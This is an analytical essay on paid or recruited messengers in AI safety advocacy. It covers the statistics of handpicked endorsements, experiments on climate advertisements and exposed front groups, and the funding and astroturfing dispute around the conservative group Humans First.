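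The comparison also overstates how much an independent endorsement proves. Even without a recruiter, there is an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred sceptics would endorse a false warning, and a reporter who wanted a surprising story could find him. The ratio of 10 applies only if the listener was already paying attention to this pastor before he spoke. The number of unprompted endorsements is more useful evidence. On the same assumptions, about twenty of the hundred would speak if the warning were true and about two if it were false, but a recruiter who presents only the best speaker hides that count.

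Recruiters may not need a long search. In a reply to Gelbach, *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, Robertson (2014) notes that lawyers seldom pick experts at random, because hiring them is expensive and their past work shows what they are likely to say. He cites a study in which only 21% of doctors who often testified about neurological birth injuries split their cases almost evenly between plaintiffs and defendants. A safety group can likewise read pastors' old sermons and choose the pastor most likely to agree. If he would endorse a true warning with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.85, his endorsement is only about 1.1 times as likely when the warning is true as when it is false. The group can still say truthfully that it approached one pastor and he agreed.

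### What restores the information

If the group did approach people without knowing their views, it can report how many it asked and how many agreed. Write k for the number who agreed out of 100. If they answered independently, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.20 / 0.02)^k × (0.80 / 0.98)^(100 − k)

With nine acceptances, the ratio is about 9.5, making the evidence nearly as strong as one independent sceptic's endorsement. With eight, it is about 0.8, which is slight evidence against the warning. A group that found only one willing speaker and published the count would give listeners very strong evidence against its own warning. The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumption of independence, but it is clear enough that refusals count against the warning, and a group that presents only its converts omits that evidence.

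*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the point with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports three heads. If he decided in advance which three flips to report, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%. A listener who knows which rule he followed can correct for it, but his true reports will badly mislead anyone who mistakes the second rule for the first.

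Counting doesn't address handpicking. For court cases, Robertson proposes that an intermediary choose a competent expert without bias, for instance at random, and keep the expert from knowing which side is asking. A party that used a favourable opinion obtained this way would have to disclose all the others it obtained through the same process. A safety group could borrow the method by letting an outside body choose twenty pastors at random, brief them without naming the sponsor and publish all twenty answers. The group would have to accept the risk that most of the pastors would be unconvinced.

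A record from before any contact shows that the group's briefing did not create the speaker's view. It keeps its full value for a listener who heard the original sermon, but it is weaker than it looks for everyone else, because going through a hundred pastors' archives to find one sermon about AI is another search. The group then also needs to report how many archives it read and how many contained a similar warning.

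The risk of a personal loss can also separate well-founded endorsements from casual ones, provided the sponsor doesn't make up the loss. Suppose a pastor is likely to lose part of his congregation if he speaks out. This might cut his probability of endorsing a true warning from 0.20 to 0.10, but cut it for a false one from 0.02 to 0.0005, because people are less sure when the evidence is thin. An endorsement found by searching through a hundred such pastors would then have a likelihood ratio of about 20 and raise the listener's confidence in the warning to 84%. The weak point is the assumption that people are less sure when they are wrong. The risk discourages half-hearted speakers, but a pastor who is wrong and completely convinced may accept it as readily as one who is right.

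Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, work out what happens when a sponsor pays the cost instead. In their model, an official wants to match the strictness of a rule to the harm that a project would do, which may be low or high. An interest group knows which it is, but wants a looser rule than the official does. If lobbying is free and the group's bias is large enough, it lobbies in both cases and the official learns nothing. If lobbying is costly, the group may do so only when the harm really is low. Write a for the gap between high and low harm, d for the size of the group's bias and c for the cost of lobbying. The official can learn the truth from whether the group lobbies if:

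a(2d − a) ≤ c ≤ a(2d + a)

When a and d are both 1, the cost has to be between 1 and 3. Below 1, the group lobbies even when the harm is high, and above 3, it does not lobby even when the harm is low.

A company that wants a loose rule can ruin this signal by secretly paying the group to lobby when the harm is high. An official who expects such payments but cannot check them all sets a rule of average strictness. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that officials would be better off if companies had to disclose these payments. But they also describe a "bear hug", in which a company openly pays a group to lobby whatever the facts turn out to be, or never to lobby. The official then knows about the payment but learns nothing from what the group does. Disclosure keeps people from overrating an endorsement, but it cannot replace the evidence an unpaid decision to speak would have provided.

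The company in the model wants loose rules however much harm the project does. AI safety groups would say they want strict rules because the danger is real, and that they would want something else if it were not. Their critics doubt this, and the model fits safety groups to the extent that the critics are right.

### Messengers who translate or open a conversation

The main objection to this arithmetic is that a messenger may be useful without being evidence that the warning is true. Sometimes a group only wants attention, as when ControlAI sponsored an episode on Hank Green's science channel. Viewers new to the subject could watch it and look into the arguments for themselves, so the size of the channel's audience mattered more than whether its host was independent or even agreed with the warning.

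A messenger can also explain AI in terms his audience already understands. A pastor can connect AI to the evangelical belief that God made people in his image, and his congregation can judge the argument by its own beliefs. The argument is no better or worse if a safety group suggested it to him.

Translation has limits, though. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer makes only true statements but chooses which ones to make. Buyers have to wonder what he left out unless they can examine the box and add up the signs themselves. A congregation can examine an argument from scripture for itself, but few members can check a claim about how an AI system behaves in a laboratory.

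Congregations thus face something like the choice in Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), *The Choice of Political Advisors*. A leader in that model has two possible advisers. One shares the leader's politics but knows less, or may only repeat what others know. The other is better informed but more biased. A pastor who passes on a safety group's briefing adds no new evidence, but he may be the only person who can explain the briefing in terms his congregation accepts.

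Finally, a messenger can show members of a group that they may hold a view without leaving the group. A search works well for this because one example is enough. If a safety group asks a hundred Baptist pastors and finds one who fears losing control of AI, that pastor shows that a Baptist pastor can sincerely fear it. The speaker has to be sincere and belong to the group, but independence matters less. One pastor cannot show that the view is common among Baptists. The social proof that Joe Allen says people seek from politicians is closer to evidence, because listeners are inferring what people like them believe.

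A single sermon can serve several of these purposes. A pastor might tell his congregation that no machine should take the place of a father, and then that AI systems will probably escape human control within ten years. His listeners can judge the first claim regardless of who suggested it. Most of them have little evidence for the second except that a man they trust believes it, so it matters a good deal whether a safety group chose him because he already believed it.

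## Experiments on recruited messengers and exposed sponsors

The worked example used invented probabilities, and real audiences may be more trusting or more suspicious than its careful listener. No published experiment on AI risk appears to have varied what people learn about a messenger's sponsor. The closest evidence comes from climate change advertisements, corporate front groups and election campaigns.

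### Conservative messengers on climate change

When Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican, first entered Congress, all he knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, and he said "that was the end of the inquiry for me". The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* describes how trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. His son, who had just reached voting age, also threatened to vote against him unless he took the environment seriously. Inglis later set out to persuade other conservatives in what he calls "the language of conservatism".

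In 2019 Inglis appeared in online advertisements for a campaign called New Climate Voices. The other speakers were Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican think tank president who had once thought climate change was a liberal hoax. Keys talked about military bases at risk from rising seas, Hayhoe about her faith, and Inglis about solutions that would not require bigger government. An AI safety group looking for unexpected messengers would want a very similar group of speakers.

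Matthew Goldberg of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and three colleagues tested the advertisements in a field experiment published in Nature Climate Change in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, they chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly divided the zip codes into treatment and control groups. From 19 July to 20 August 2019, the campaign showed its videos in the treatment areas through Facebook, YouTube and banner advertisements, reaching each person about seven times on average.

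The researchers surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign and a different 1,600 afterwards. The second survey included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents, and half of all respondents lived in treatment areas. Its results for Republicans were striking:

| Belief | Republicans in control areas | Republicans in treatment areas |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% |
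| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% |

*How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021) also reports that Republicans' worry about global warming rose 13 points and the importance they gave it rose 11 points. Etter-Krause was writing for Basis Technologies, which placed the advertisements and sells similar campaigns, but her figures for the three beliefs in the table match those from The Journalist's Resource.

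These are large effects for a month of advertising. By comparison, polls cited by The Christian Science Monitor show that the share of Republican voters at least somewhat concerned about global warming rose by only 6% in a decade. Either the advertisements were exceptionally good or much of the change was temporary. We can't tell which, because the researchers did not repeat the survey months later.

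Chance may also explain some of the results. If about half of the 540 Republicans lived in treatment areas, the 7-point difference in belief that global warming is real has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The 10-point and 16-point differences are well outside their margins. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because the researchers randomised whole zip codes rather than individuals.

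The campaign also chose favourable conditions. Basis used voter records and statistical models to find people who neither firmly accepted nor firmly denied climate change. Goldberg told Grist, an environmental news site, that people in the political middle are easier to persuade. He also expected people in mixed districts to be more persuadable because they hear their views challenged more often. A congregation in which nearly everyone votes the same way might react less.

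### How much the messengers contributed

Goldberg and colleagues expected the advertisements to work because Republicans would see the speakers as their own. The results for Democrats complicate this explanation, because the increases were almost as large as among Republicans even though Democrats don't share a party with Inglis. In the treatment areas, 93% of Democrats said global warming was real, against 87% in the control areas, and 85% said humans were causing it, against 76%. Democrats may have been impressed that a Republican accepted climate change, because they didn't expect it. The arguments themselves may also have persuaded people in both parties. The overall results still depended mostly on Republicans, and most Democrats already held these views.

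The experiment compared advertisements that combined the messengers with conservative arguments against no advertisements at all, so it could not separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message. That would have required a version in which someone else gave the same arguments, such as a Democratic senator reading Keys's lines about flooded bases. If that version had moved Republicans just as much, a campaign would not have needed to find a general.

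The speakers also had expertise in what they discussed. Hayhoe is a climate scientist, and Keys was talking about military bases after a career in the Air Force. The results are therefore weak evidence of how conservatives would react to a pastor who warns that AI systems will escape human control.

Inglis also held his views before the advertisements, so he does well on the test of whether a messenger would have spoken without the sponsor. Taylor, too, appeared as someone who had already changed his mind. The experiment is therefore evidence about promoting existing converts, and gives no direct evidence about a group that briefs a pastor who has never thought about AI and films him a month later.

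The sponsor's identity was also complicated. Etter-Krause describes New Climate Voices as an organisation launched by conservative leaders in science, religious life and government. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers helped develop the videos. Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate*, a web page presenting the videos, credits the speakers with preparing the messages and lists Yale's climate programme and the public relations firm Fenton Communications among those who tested them. None of these accounts covers what viewers were told about who paid for the advertisements. The experiment also did not compare viewers who knew about the sponsor with viewers who did not. It shows that cultivated conservative messengers can persuade, but not whether they would still persuade viewers who knew how the campaign came about.

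The gain was also in belief, and Goldberg and colleagues say that changing basic beliefs does not always change behaviour or policy preferences. John Curtis, a Utah Republican who founded a climate caucus in the House of Representatives, accepted that climate change was a problem but still saw "a role for fossil fuels". Conservatives could likewise come to fear AI but reject the regulation an AI safety group wants.

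### Did the advertisements backfire?

A campaign can produce an average gain and still put some people off. Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire*, looked for such people in the data from the New Climate Voices experiment. They reproduced the 7-point rise among Republicans. They then trained two models, one on people in control areas and one on people in treatment areas, to predict beliefs from 11 characteristics, including age, ethnicity and party. The difference between the two predictions estimates how the advertisements would affect a person with those characteristics.

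Among the tenth of the sample that the models predicted would react worst, belief in global warming was 45 percentage points lower for those in treatment areas. Among the tenth predicted to react best, it was 64 points higher. The first group tended to be white and middle-aged, and the second younger and non-white.

The method probably exaggerates both figures. For each test, Harinen and colleagues drew 1,600 people at random from the original data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and then set aside a fifth of the sample to check the models. On average, more than half of the people in that fifth would have had an exact copy among the people used for training, so a model that had partly memorised their answers would seem good at predicting them.

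The paper also contains simpler regressions that avoid this problem. Belief was about 22 points higher with the advertisements among Black respondents and 23 points higher among people aged 18 to 24. It was about 1 point lower among white respondents, 6 points lower among people aged 45 to 54, and 8 points lower among those aged 55 to 64, but none of these three declines is clearly different from zero. So there is only weak evidence that the advertisements alienated white or middle-aged people, and little sign that they persuaded many of them. This should worry a group that plans to reach older white conservatives through similar messengers. Harinen and colleagues recommend small randomised pilots before a full campaign, which would be sensible for AI campaigns too.

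### What exposure does to a front group

Hidden sponsors can persuade people. Lock and Seele cite an earlier experiment by Cho and colleagues in which people who used astroturf websites about global warming became more uncertain about its causes than people who used grassroots sites.

Pfau and colleagues tested this with students from introductory communication classes at three universities in the American Midwest. Four sessions took place over four weeks in April, and 204 students completed all of them. The researchers used three real front groups whose names suggested support for causes that the groups in practice resisted:

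- The National Wetlands Coalition, backed by ExxonMobil among others, opposed federal limits on developing wetlands.
- Citizens for Better Medicare, backed by Merck and other companies, opposed federal control of prescription prices.
- Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included Pepsi-Cola, opposed regulation to reduce litter.

Each student initially supported the government action that their assigned group opposed. In the third session, the students read a press release of about 440 words giving the front group's arguments. A week later, they read a news story of similar length that revealed the group's corporate sponsor and real aims. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

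| | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Corporate sponsor's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Corporate sponsor's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

The press release changed opinions on the issue by only about a quarter of a point. It raised the front group's credibility by more, but the news story then cut that credibility by nearly a full point, leaving it well below where it had started. The sponsors gained nothing significant from the press release, because the students did not yet know of the sponsors' involvement, but the news story still hurt the sponsors. The press release accounted for about 2% of the variation in views on the issue, while the fall in the front groups' credibility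 and reputation below their starting levels accounted for 21% and 27%.

A sponsor therefore stood to lose much more in reputation than it gained in persuasion. The students had little reason to care about the National Wetlands Coalition, and most had probably never thought about it. Someone who has listened to a pastor for twenty years has more trust to lose, but she also has more evidence about him, so she might forgive a hidden grant more easily than a stranger would. Pfau and colleagues' results cannot show which of these matters more.

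The design has other weaknesses. Every student read both the press release and the news story, so there was no comparison group to show how opinions would have changed without them. Besides the corporate funding, the news story revealed that a group with "wetlands" in its name was fighting limits on building in wetlands. A reader might resent that even if the group had no corporate backer. When a safety group secretly pays a pastor to warn about AI, the pastor's stated aim may still be his real one, and part of the backlash in the experiment would then not apply.

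Pfau and colleagues name two further limits. Students' political attitudes are less stable than older people's, so the experiment may overstate the effects of both the campaign and its exposure. The researchers also gave the students each text and asked questions about it, whereas outside a classroom many people who saw the original campaign would never see the correction.

### Warning the audience in advance

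Some of the students had received a warning meant to inoculate them. In persuasion research, inoculation means giving people a weak form of an argument in advance, along with reasons to reject it, so that they resist a stronger version later. In the second session, 116 students read a 648-word text about how common and deceptive front groups are in general, while the other 88 read a magazine column about swearing in politics. The researchers attributed the warning to "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", a group they had invented.

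Splitting the students this way changes the picture of what exposure achieved:

| Support for government action | At the start | After the press release | After the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without a warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Students with a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |

Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure "totally negates" the influence of front-group campaigns. That is true of the average across all the students, but not of those who had no warning. Their support fell by 0.38 points, and the news story restored only 0.14, a little over a third of the loss. With 88 students, the remaining gap could be partly chance. But most real audiences have had no such warning, and for them the results suggest that an argument can keep some of its effect after its sponsor loses credibility.

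A sponsor that cares only about one vote next month might accept the risk of exposure, since some of the persuasive effect would remain. Much of the damage would fall on its messenger. A pastor has to face the same congregation the following Sunday, and an AI safety group will need to recruit other pastors after him.

The warning had a modest effect. It reduced the damage that the press release did to students' support, and it led them to produce more and stronger counterarguments. But it did not make them think worse of the front groups.

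Critics of the AI safety movement are already giving conservatives a similar warning. Shyam Sankar's attack on effective altruism leads readers to expect hidden sponsors before any particular pastor has spoken. If people react as the students did, a listener who has read Sankar might still respect her pastor but be harder to persuade about AI, even if the pastor has taken no money. However, Pfau and colleagues chose students who already had an opinion to protect, so their result may not apply to the many people who have no settled view about AI escaping human control.

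### Distrust of other groups

Lock and Seele compared astroturfing with a more honest campaign for the same cause. They based their scenarios on a 2013 Swiss referendum on limiting executives' signing bonuses and severance payments. A student job agency had advertised for people to argue against the limits online under false identities as "critical citizens". The agency was working for the public relations firm that ran the campaign of Economiesuisse, the main Swiss business association. Economiesuisse denied any involvement.

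The researchers invited 220 business students at a German university and obtained 82 valid responses. Some students read an anonymized version of the Swiss astroturfing case. Others read about a pro-business student association that worked with the business lobby to argue against the same proposal. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' average trust in the lobby was 2.82 in the astroturfing case and 3.58 in the other. The average authenticity scores were 3.30 and 3.74. The difference in trust was statistically significant, but the difference in authenticity just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

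Even the more honest campaign scored below the middle of the scale for trust. That campaign is the closer comparison for a religious group that openly works with an AI safety charity, and its score suggests that avoiding deception does not by itself make an audience trust a sponsor. But the students may have disliked a business lobby defending executives' bonuses. Lock and Seele also asked about the organisation behind the campaign, so the answers do not directly measure how authentic the students would have found an individual messenger.

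Students who thought astroturfing was common trusted the organisation less, whichever version they had read. Perceived frequency explained about 10% of the variation in trust. Lock and Seele treat perceived frequency as the cause, but cynical people may both assume that astroturfing is common and distrust any organisation they read about. If the effect is real, it resembles the one in the calculation of suspicion, where expecting a search for speakers made even an unrecruited pastor less convincing.

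Edward Walker, whose book on grassroots consultants supplied the Wal-Mart case, and Andrew Le concluded in 2022 that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations generally, including groups that had no part in the deception. This is a serious problem for AI safety groups. A charity that has always disclosed its donors may find that reporters and congregations trust it less after another charity is found to have hidden its funding.

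How far the distrust would spread probably depends on which group people think the offender represents. Research on betrayal has found that people become warier of others who share a group label with the person who let them down, but not of people in general. If a newspaper revealed that an AI safety group had secretly paid a Baptist pastor, readers who saw it as a story about effective altruists might distrust other safety groups, while those who saw it as a story about pastors might distrust other pastors who speak about AI. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common.

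Clergy and officers may also lose trust if their advocacy looks political. Survey research suggests that people on both the left and the right have less trust in institutions that look politicised, even those that lean their own way, and that the distrust can extend to a whole profession. A conservative who agrees with her pastor about AI might still dislike hearing him campaign for a bill, even if he has no sponsor.

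### Disclosure from the outset

Pfau and colleagues measured exposure, in which someone else reveals a tie that the sponsor had concealed. This differs from a pastor announcing a grant at the start of his sermon, which lets listeners take the grant into account before they decide what to believe and leaves less for a reporter to reveal later. Alloing and colleagues, in their review of astroturfing research, cite work suggesting that trust suffers when people realise they have been misled. An early announcement should avoid most of that damage.

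Exposing a message's sponsor may make the message less persuasive. Political scientists have studied this with American election advertisements, where groups with bland names often attack candidates using money from donors the viewer has never heard of. Experiments by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, and by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, found that such attacks became somewhat less persuasive when people learned about the donors, apparently because viewers had been giving an unfamiliar group the benefit of the doubt.

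An attack ad on a candidate is quite different from a sermon, and its viewers have no relationship with the narrator. The result still matters for AI safety groups because it suggests a trade-off. A group that conceals its sponsorship keeps the full persuasive effect until it is exposed, and then loses a great deal of trust. Disclosing the sponsorship makes the message somewhat less persuasive from the start but reduces the later risk. How much disclosure would weaken a trusted pastor's message is unknown, and the effect could be very small if his congregation cares mainly about whether he believes what he is saying.

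The type of sponsor probably matters too. The sponsors Pfau and colleagues studied were companies that stood to gain money from the policies their front groups promoted, and the one Lock and Seele studied was a business lobby. A philanthropic donor usually has no comparable profit at stake, so listeners might see its grant as support for good work rather than payment for an opinion. AI safety donors can't count on this, because their critics accuse them of ideology more often than greed. Critics can also point to a financial motive, since some of these donors invested early in Anthropic.

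For the same reason, the wording of a disclosure could change its effect. "A charity paid for this workshop" and "a foundation associated with effective altruism paid for this workshop" could both be true of the same grant, but a conservative congregation might react very differently to them. The vaguer wording also omits a fact that a reporter could later expose.

### Applying the evidence to a pastor

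The pastor described earlier runs workshops on a safety group's $40,000 grant and announces the grant at each one. The climate experiment gives some reason to think he could persuade undecided conservatives, particularly with arguments drawn from his own experience and faith. It gives much less reason to expect success with older listeners, or on technical questions he knows only from a briefing. The results on exposure apply weakly to him because he discloses the grant himself. They would apply more strongly if the safety group also edited his talks, or if the group's own money came from a donor he had not named.

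The pastor's audience also differs from the ones researchers have studied. The students in the exposure experiments were judging organisations they did not know, and the people who saw the climate advertisements were watching strangers online. A pastor's congregation can question him after the service and see whether his views change when the grant ends. Clergy who attend his workshops know him less well, but they are used to judging other preachers. These differences might make a declared grant nearly harmless, or more damaging if people expect a pastor, unlike a lobbyist, to refuse such money.

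A fairly simple experiment could answer much of this. Researchers would film a pastor giving a short talk about AI and randomly assign each viewer to one of four versions. The first would not mention funding. In the second, the pastor would announce a grant from a named AI safety group at the start. In the third, viewers would learn of the same grant from a news story a week later. In the fourth, he would announce a grant from his own denomination, to show whether people object to the safety group or to any grant at all. The researchers would then ask viewers for their opinions of AI, the pastor and other pastors who speak about AI, and repeat the questions some months later.

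The researchers would need about 1,500 people for each version, or 6,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35% in the share of people who agree with the pastor. The climate experiment had about 270 Republicans in each group it compared, enough to detect differences of about 12 points reliably. Also filming an ordinary AI safety campaigner giving the same talk would double the size of the study, but it would show whether the pastor was worth recruiting.

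## Humans First and the recruitment of conservative organisers

Humans First, a campaign group, is the best-documented attempt to recruit conservative organisers. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI and has a lobbying arm. Two of the Center's staff incorporated Humans First in January 2026. By April its chair was Amy Kremer, a Trump supporter who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kremer describes the group as a conservative grassroots movement, while its opponents call it astroturf.

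The fullest account of its history is *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, published in August 2026 by Transformer, which covers AI policy. The article discloses that Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which also gave millions of dollars to the Center. That is a reason for caution, but the article relies heavily on interviews with the people involved, and outlets hostile to Humans First have reported the same facts about who incorporated it.

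### From Joe Allen's idea to Amy Kremer's group

Joe Allen was a concert rigger before he became a technology writer and spent five years talking about AI on Steve Bannon's War Room podcast. He mainly criticises transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. He thinks it should worry Christians because it puts human invention above God's creation. Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would bring collective ruin, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to build a movement on, even if exaggerated. By May 2025 he was summing up his view as "Humans First".

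In 2025 Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the Center's executive director and managing director. Allen says they began discussing a new group that summer. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also invited him to a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. Allen confirmed the invitation to The Verge, according to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*. About 90 political and civic leaders attended, and the signatories of the resulting declaration included Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation.

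That same month, Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a special projects associate at the Center, incorporated what became Humans First. It was to be nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing. Members of the Center asked people in AI safety, including Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who could lead the conservative half. Steinhauser recommended Kremer, who had met Allen in December. Humans First says that Tom Gaitens, now one of its advisers, also helped to recruit her.

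Steinhauser already knew Kremer's background. Both had been early organisers in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Kremer had helped to run its national bus tours and later set up several pro-Trump groups, including Women for Trump. She had also promoted the false theory that Barack Obama was born abroad and denied that Trump lost the 2020 election. Steinhauser told Transformer that he valued her ability to handle the media and inspire people to act.

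Humans First launched in March and held nine town halls in its first weeks. Kremer, then its director of conservative coalitions, led a delegation to the office of the speaker of the Florida House to demand a vote on the state's proposed AI Bill of Rights. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, led its left wing. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, attended a town hall in a Manhattan church. All three organisers who spoke there had backgrounds on the left, and Allen sat in a back corner. The organisers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including Anthropic.

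Half an hour into the Manhattan meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking the group. His post drew over 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been a target of such campaigns, called the essay "troubling".

A month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair. Allen, who preferred a nonpartisan group, left. McCoy began setting up the left wing as a separate organisation but quit before it was finished. Kremer hired staff and advisers from Trump's campaigns and first administration, as well as Cathy Latham, who had signed an alternate ballot in 2020 certifying that Trump had won Georgia.

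On 18 May the group published a letter to Trump with more than 60 signatories, including Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. It compared such systems to nuclear technology and aircraft. Even White House officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

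Humans First then turned to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. In June it announced a day of protest in at least 13 places in five states. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) presented this as a conservative campaign. Local groups could sign themselves up, and the plan grew. On 18 July, opponents of data centres held 142 protests in 42 states, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*. Four days later Kremer was meeting members of Congress. The group also announced a September bus tour modelled on the Tea Party's.

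### The Center's loan and Moskovitz's money

Humans First started with a loan from the Center. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, told NBC News in March that the group would repay it from donations. In August Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and would step up its fundraising over the next several months. She would not give the amount. Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about whether it had other funders.

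Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends Moskovitz's fortune, gave the Center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. In a May interview for the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer said of Moskovitz, "We have not taken any money from him." She added that he had not donated to the Center for several years and that Humans First had separated from it before she joined.

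Her first claim is consistent with everything published so far, if it means that Moskovitz never paid Humans First directly. His money also can't easily be traced through the Center, which may well have lent Humans First somebody else's money if the foundation's last grant came in 2023 or early 2024. But the foundation's grants helped to build the Center, whose staff thought up Humans First, incorporated it and lent it money. Moskovitz's money therefore probably contributed to Humans First indirectly, even if none of it went into the loan.

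Kremer's claim about the separation is weaker. Humans First was a separate legal entity from January, but people from the Center had created it and helped find her. According to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Zhang and Agarwal also incorporated a companion lobbying organisation two months later, which would have been around the launch. Kremer was already working for Humans First by then.

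Unlike a grant, a loan pushes the borrower to find other donors, which should make it more independent once it has repaid the money. Until then, the Center has influence as a creditor, since it could demand payment or choose not to. If it never collects, the loan will in effect have been a gift. Outsiders can't judge how much this matters without knowing the amount. A debt of $50,000 would be minor for a national campaign, while one of $2 million might decide whether the group survives.

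### The astroturfing charge

Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer and publisher of The Dossier, wrote the essay that Sacks shared. He argues that effective altruists, knowing how conservatives regard them, needed a group that did not appear to come from their movement. As evidence, he points out that Zhang and Agarwal did not advertise their jobs at the Center when they created Humans First, that its website did not name them as founders, and that its early Instagram account showed mostly staff from organisations aligned with effective altruism. After the April change, he told readers that a campaign can replace "the wrapper on a product" but cannot change an authentic movement's ideology.

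Schachtel was right about who founded Humans First, and the group has not disputed it. His claim that it is a "censorship vehicle" is much less convincing. The May letter's reasons for testing are that AI might help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, none of which is about political opinions.

He also concedes that Bannon and Beck may be sincere, since both had spent years warning about transhumanism. He writes that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." This fairly describes a search for existing sympathisers, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that "all of it is astroturf", because harvested views are still real.

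The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, made a broader charge in a late-April report on the political influence of effective altruist donors and people at Anthropic. Its summary of the report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, says these donors have spent $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion, and lists the Center among their "front groups". It puts their political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. According to the Washington Examiner, the report also claims that the movement has hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as cover. It warns that the movement will "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats keep control of the money and the agenda.

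The large totals are poor evidence about Humans First, because Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion and the foundation pays for many things besides AI policy. In the press statement *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti describes the whole sum as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes", although by the project's own figures only about a tenth was political giving. The statement also attributes the 99.8% to Anthropic's founders, board and employees, whereas the summary attributes it to the whole network of donors. The claim about hiring Republicans is more relevant. It fits how the Center went looking for someone like Kremer, but it fits the group after April less well, because conservatives then filled most of the visible posts.

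A smaller piece of evidence came from Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a right-wing organisation that investigates nonprofits. Thayer noticed that Humans First's privacy policy named Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, treats this as stronger evidence than the group's membership. But the group began with a left wing and could have kept its old software. The article also describes the group's nonpartisan label as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the group used the label before it took that position.

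Some critics have interests of their own:

- Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. The Innovation Council promotes Trump's plan for AI and has mocked the turnout at Humans First's protests.
- Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Musk runs an AI company.
- Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a French officer who led the storming of the Bastille, runs Build American AI. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes it as an affiliate of Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee.
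- Logan Dobson, who claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of the group's protesters were AI-generated, works for Targeted Victory. One of the two men who run Leading the Future co-founded that firm.

The Bull Moose Project is harder to classify. It is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, but it has also opposed large technology companies. According to the Wikipedia article *Bull Moose Project*, it asked candidates in the 2024 elections to refuse donations from Big Tech, much as Humans First later asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies.

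These ties help explain why critics moved so quickly from the facts about the Center's role to claims about censorship and fake crowds, but the ties don't make those facts less true.

### What Allen and Kremer replied

Allen denied that anyone had used him, telling NBC News "I have not been head-hunted and stooged" and that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. The Center tried to distance itself from effective altruism, with which critics associate it, writing on X that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, "the better". This defence was odd because the Center had accepted millions of dollars from the movement's largest foundation, although taking a grant does not commit the recipient to the donor's philosophy.

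Kremer told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. She also appealed to her record, saying, "If I were for sale, I would have sold out a long time ago." These replies are good evidence that she is sincere, but Schachtel's charge could be true even if she did not know who was behind the group.

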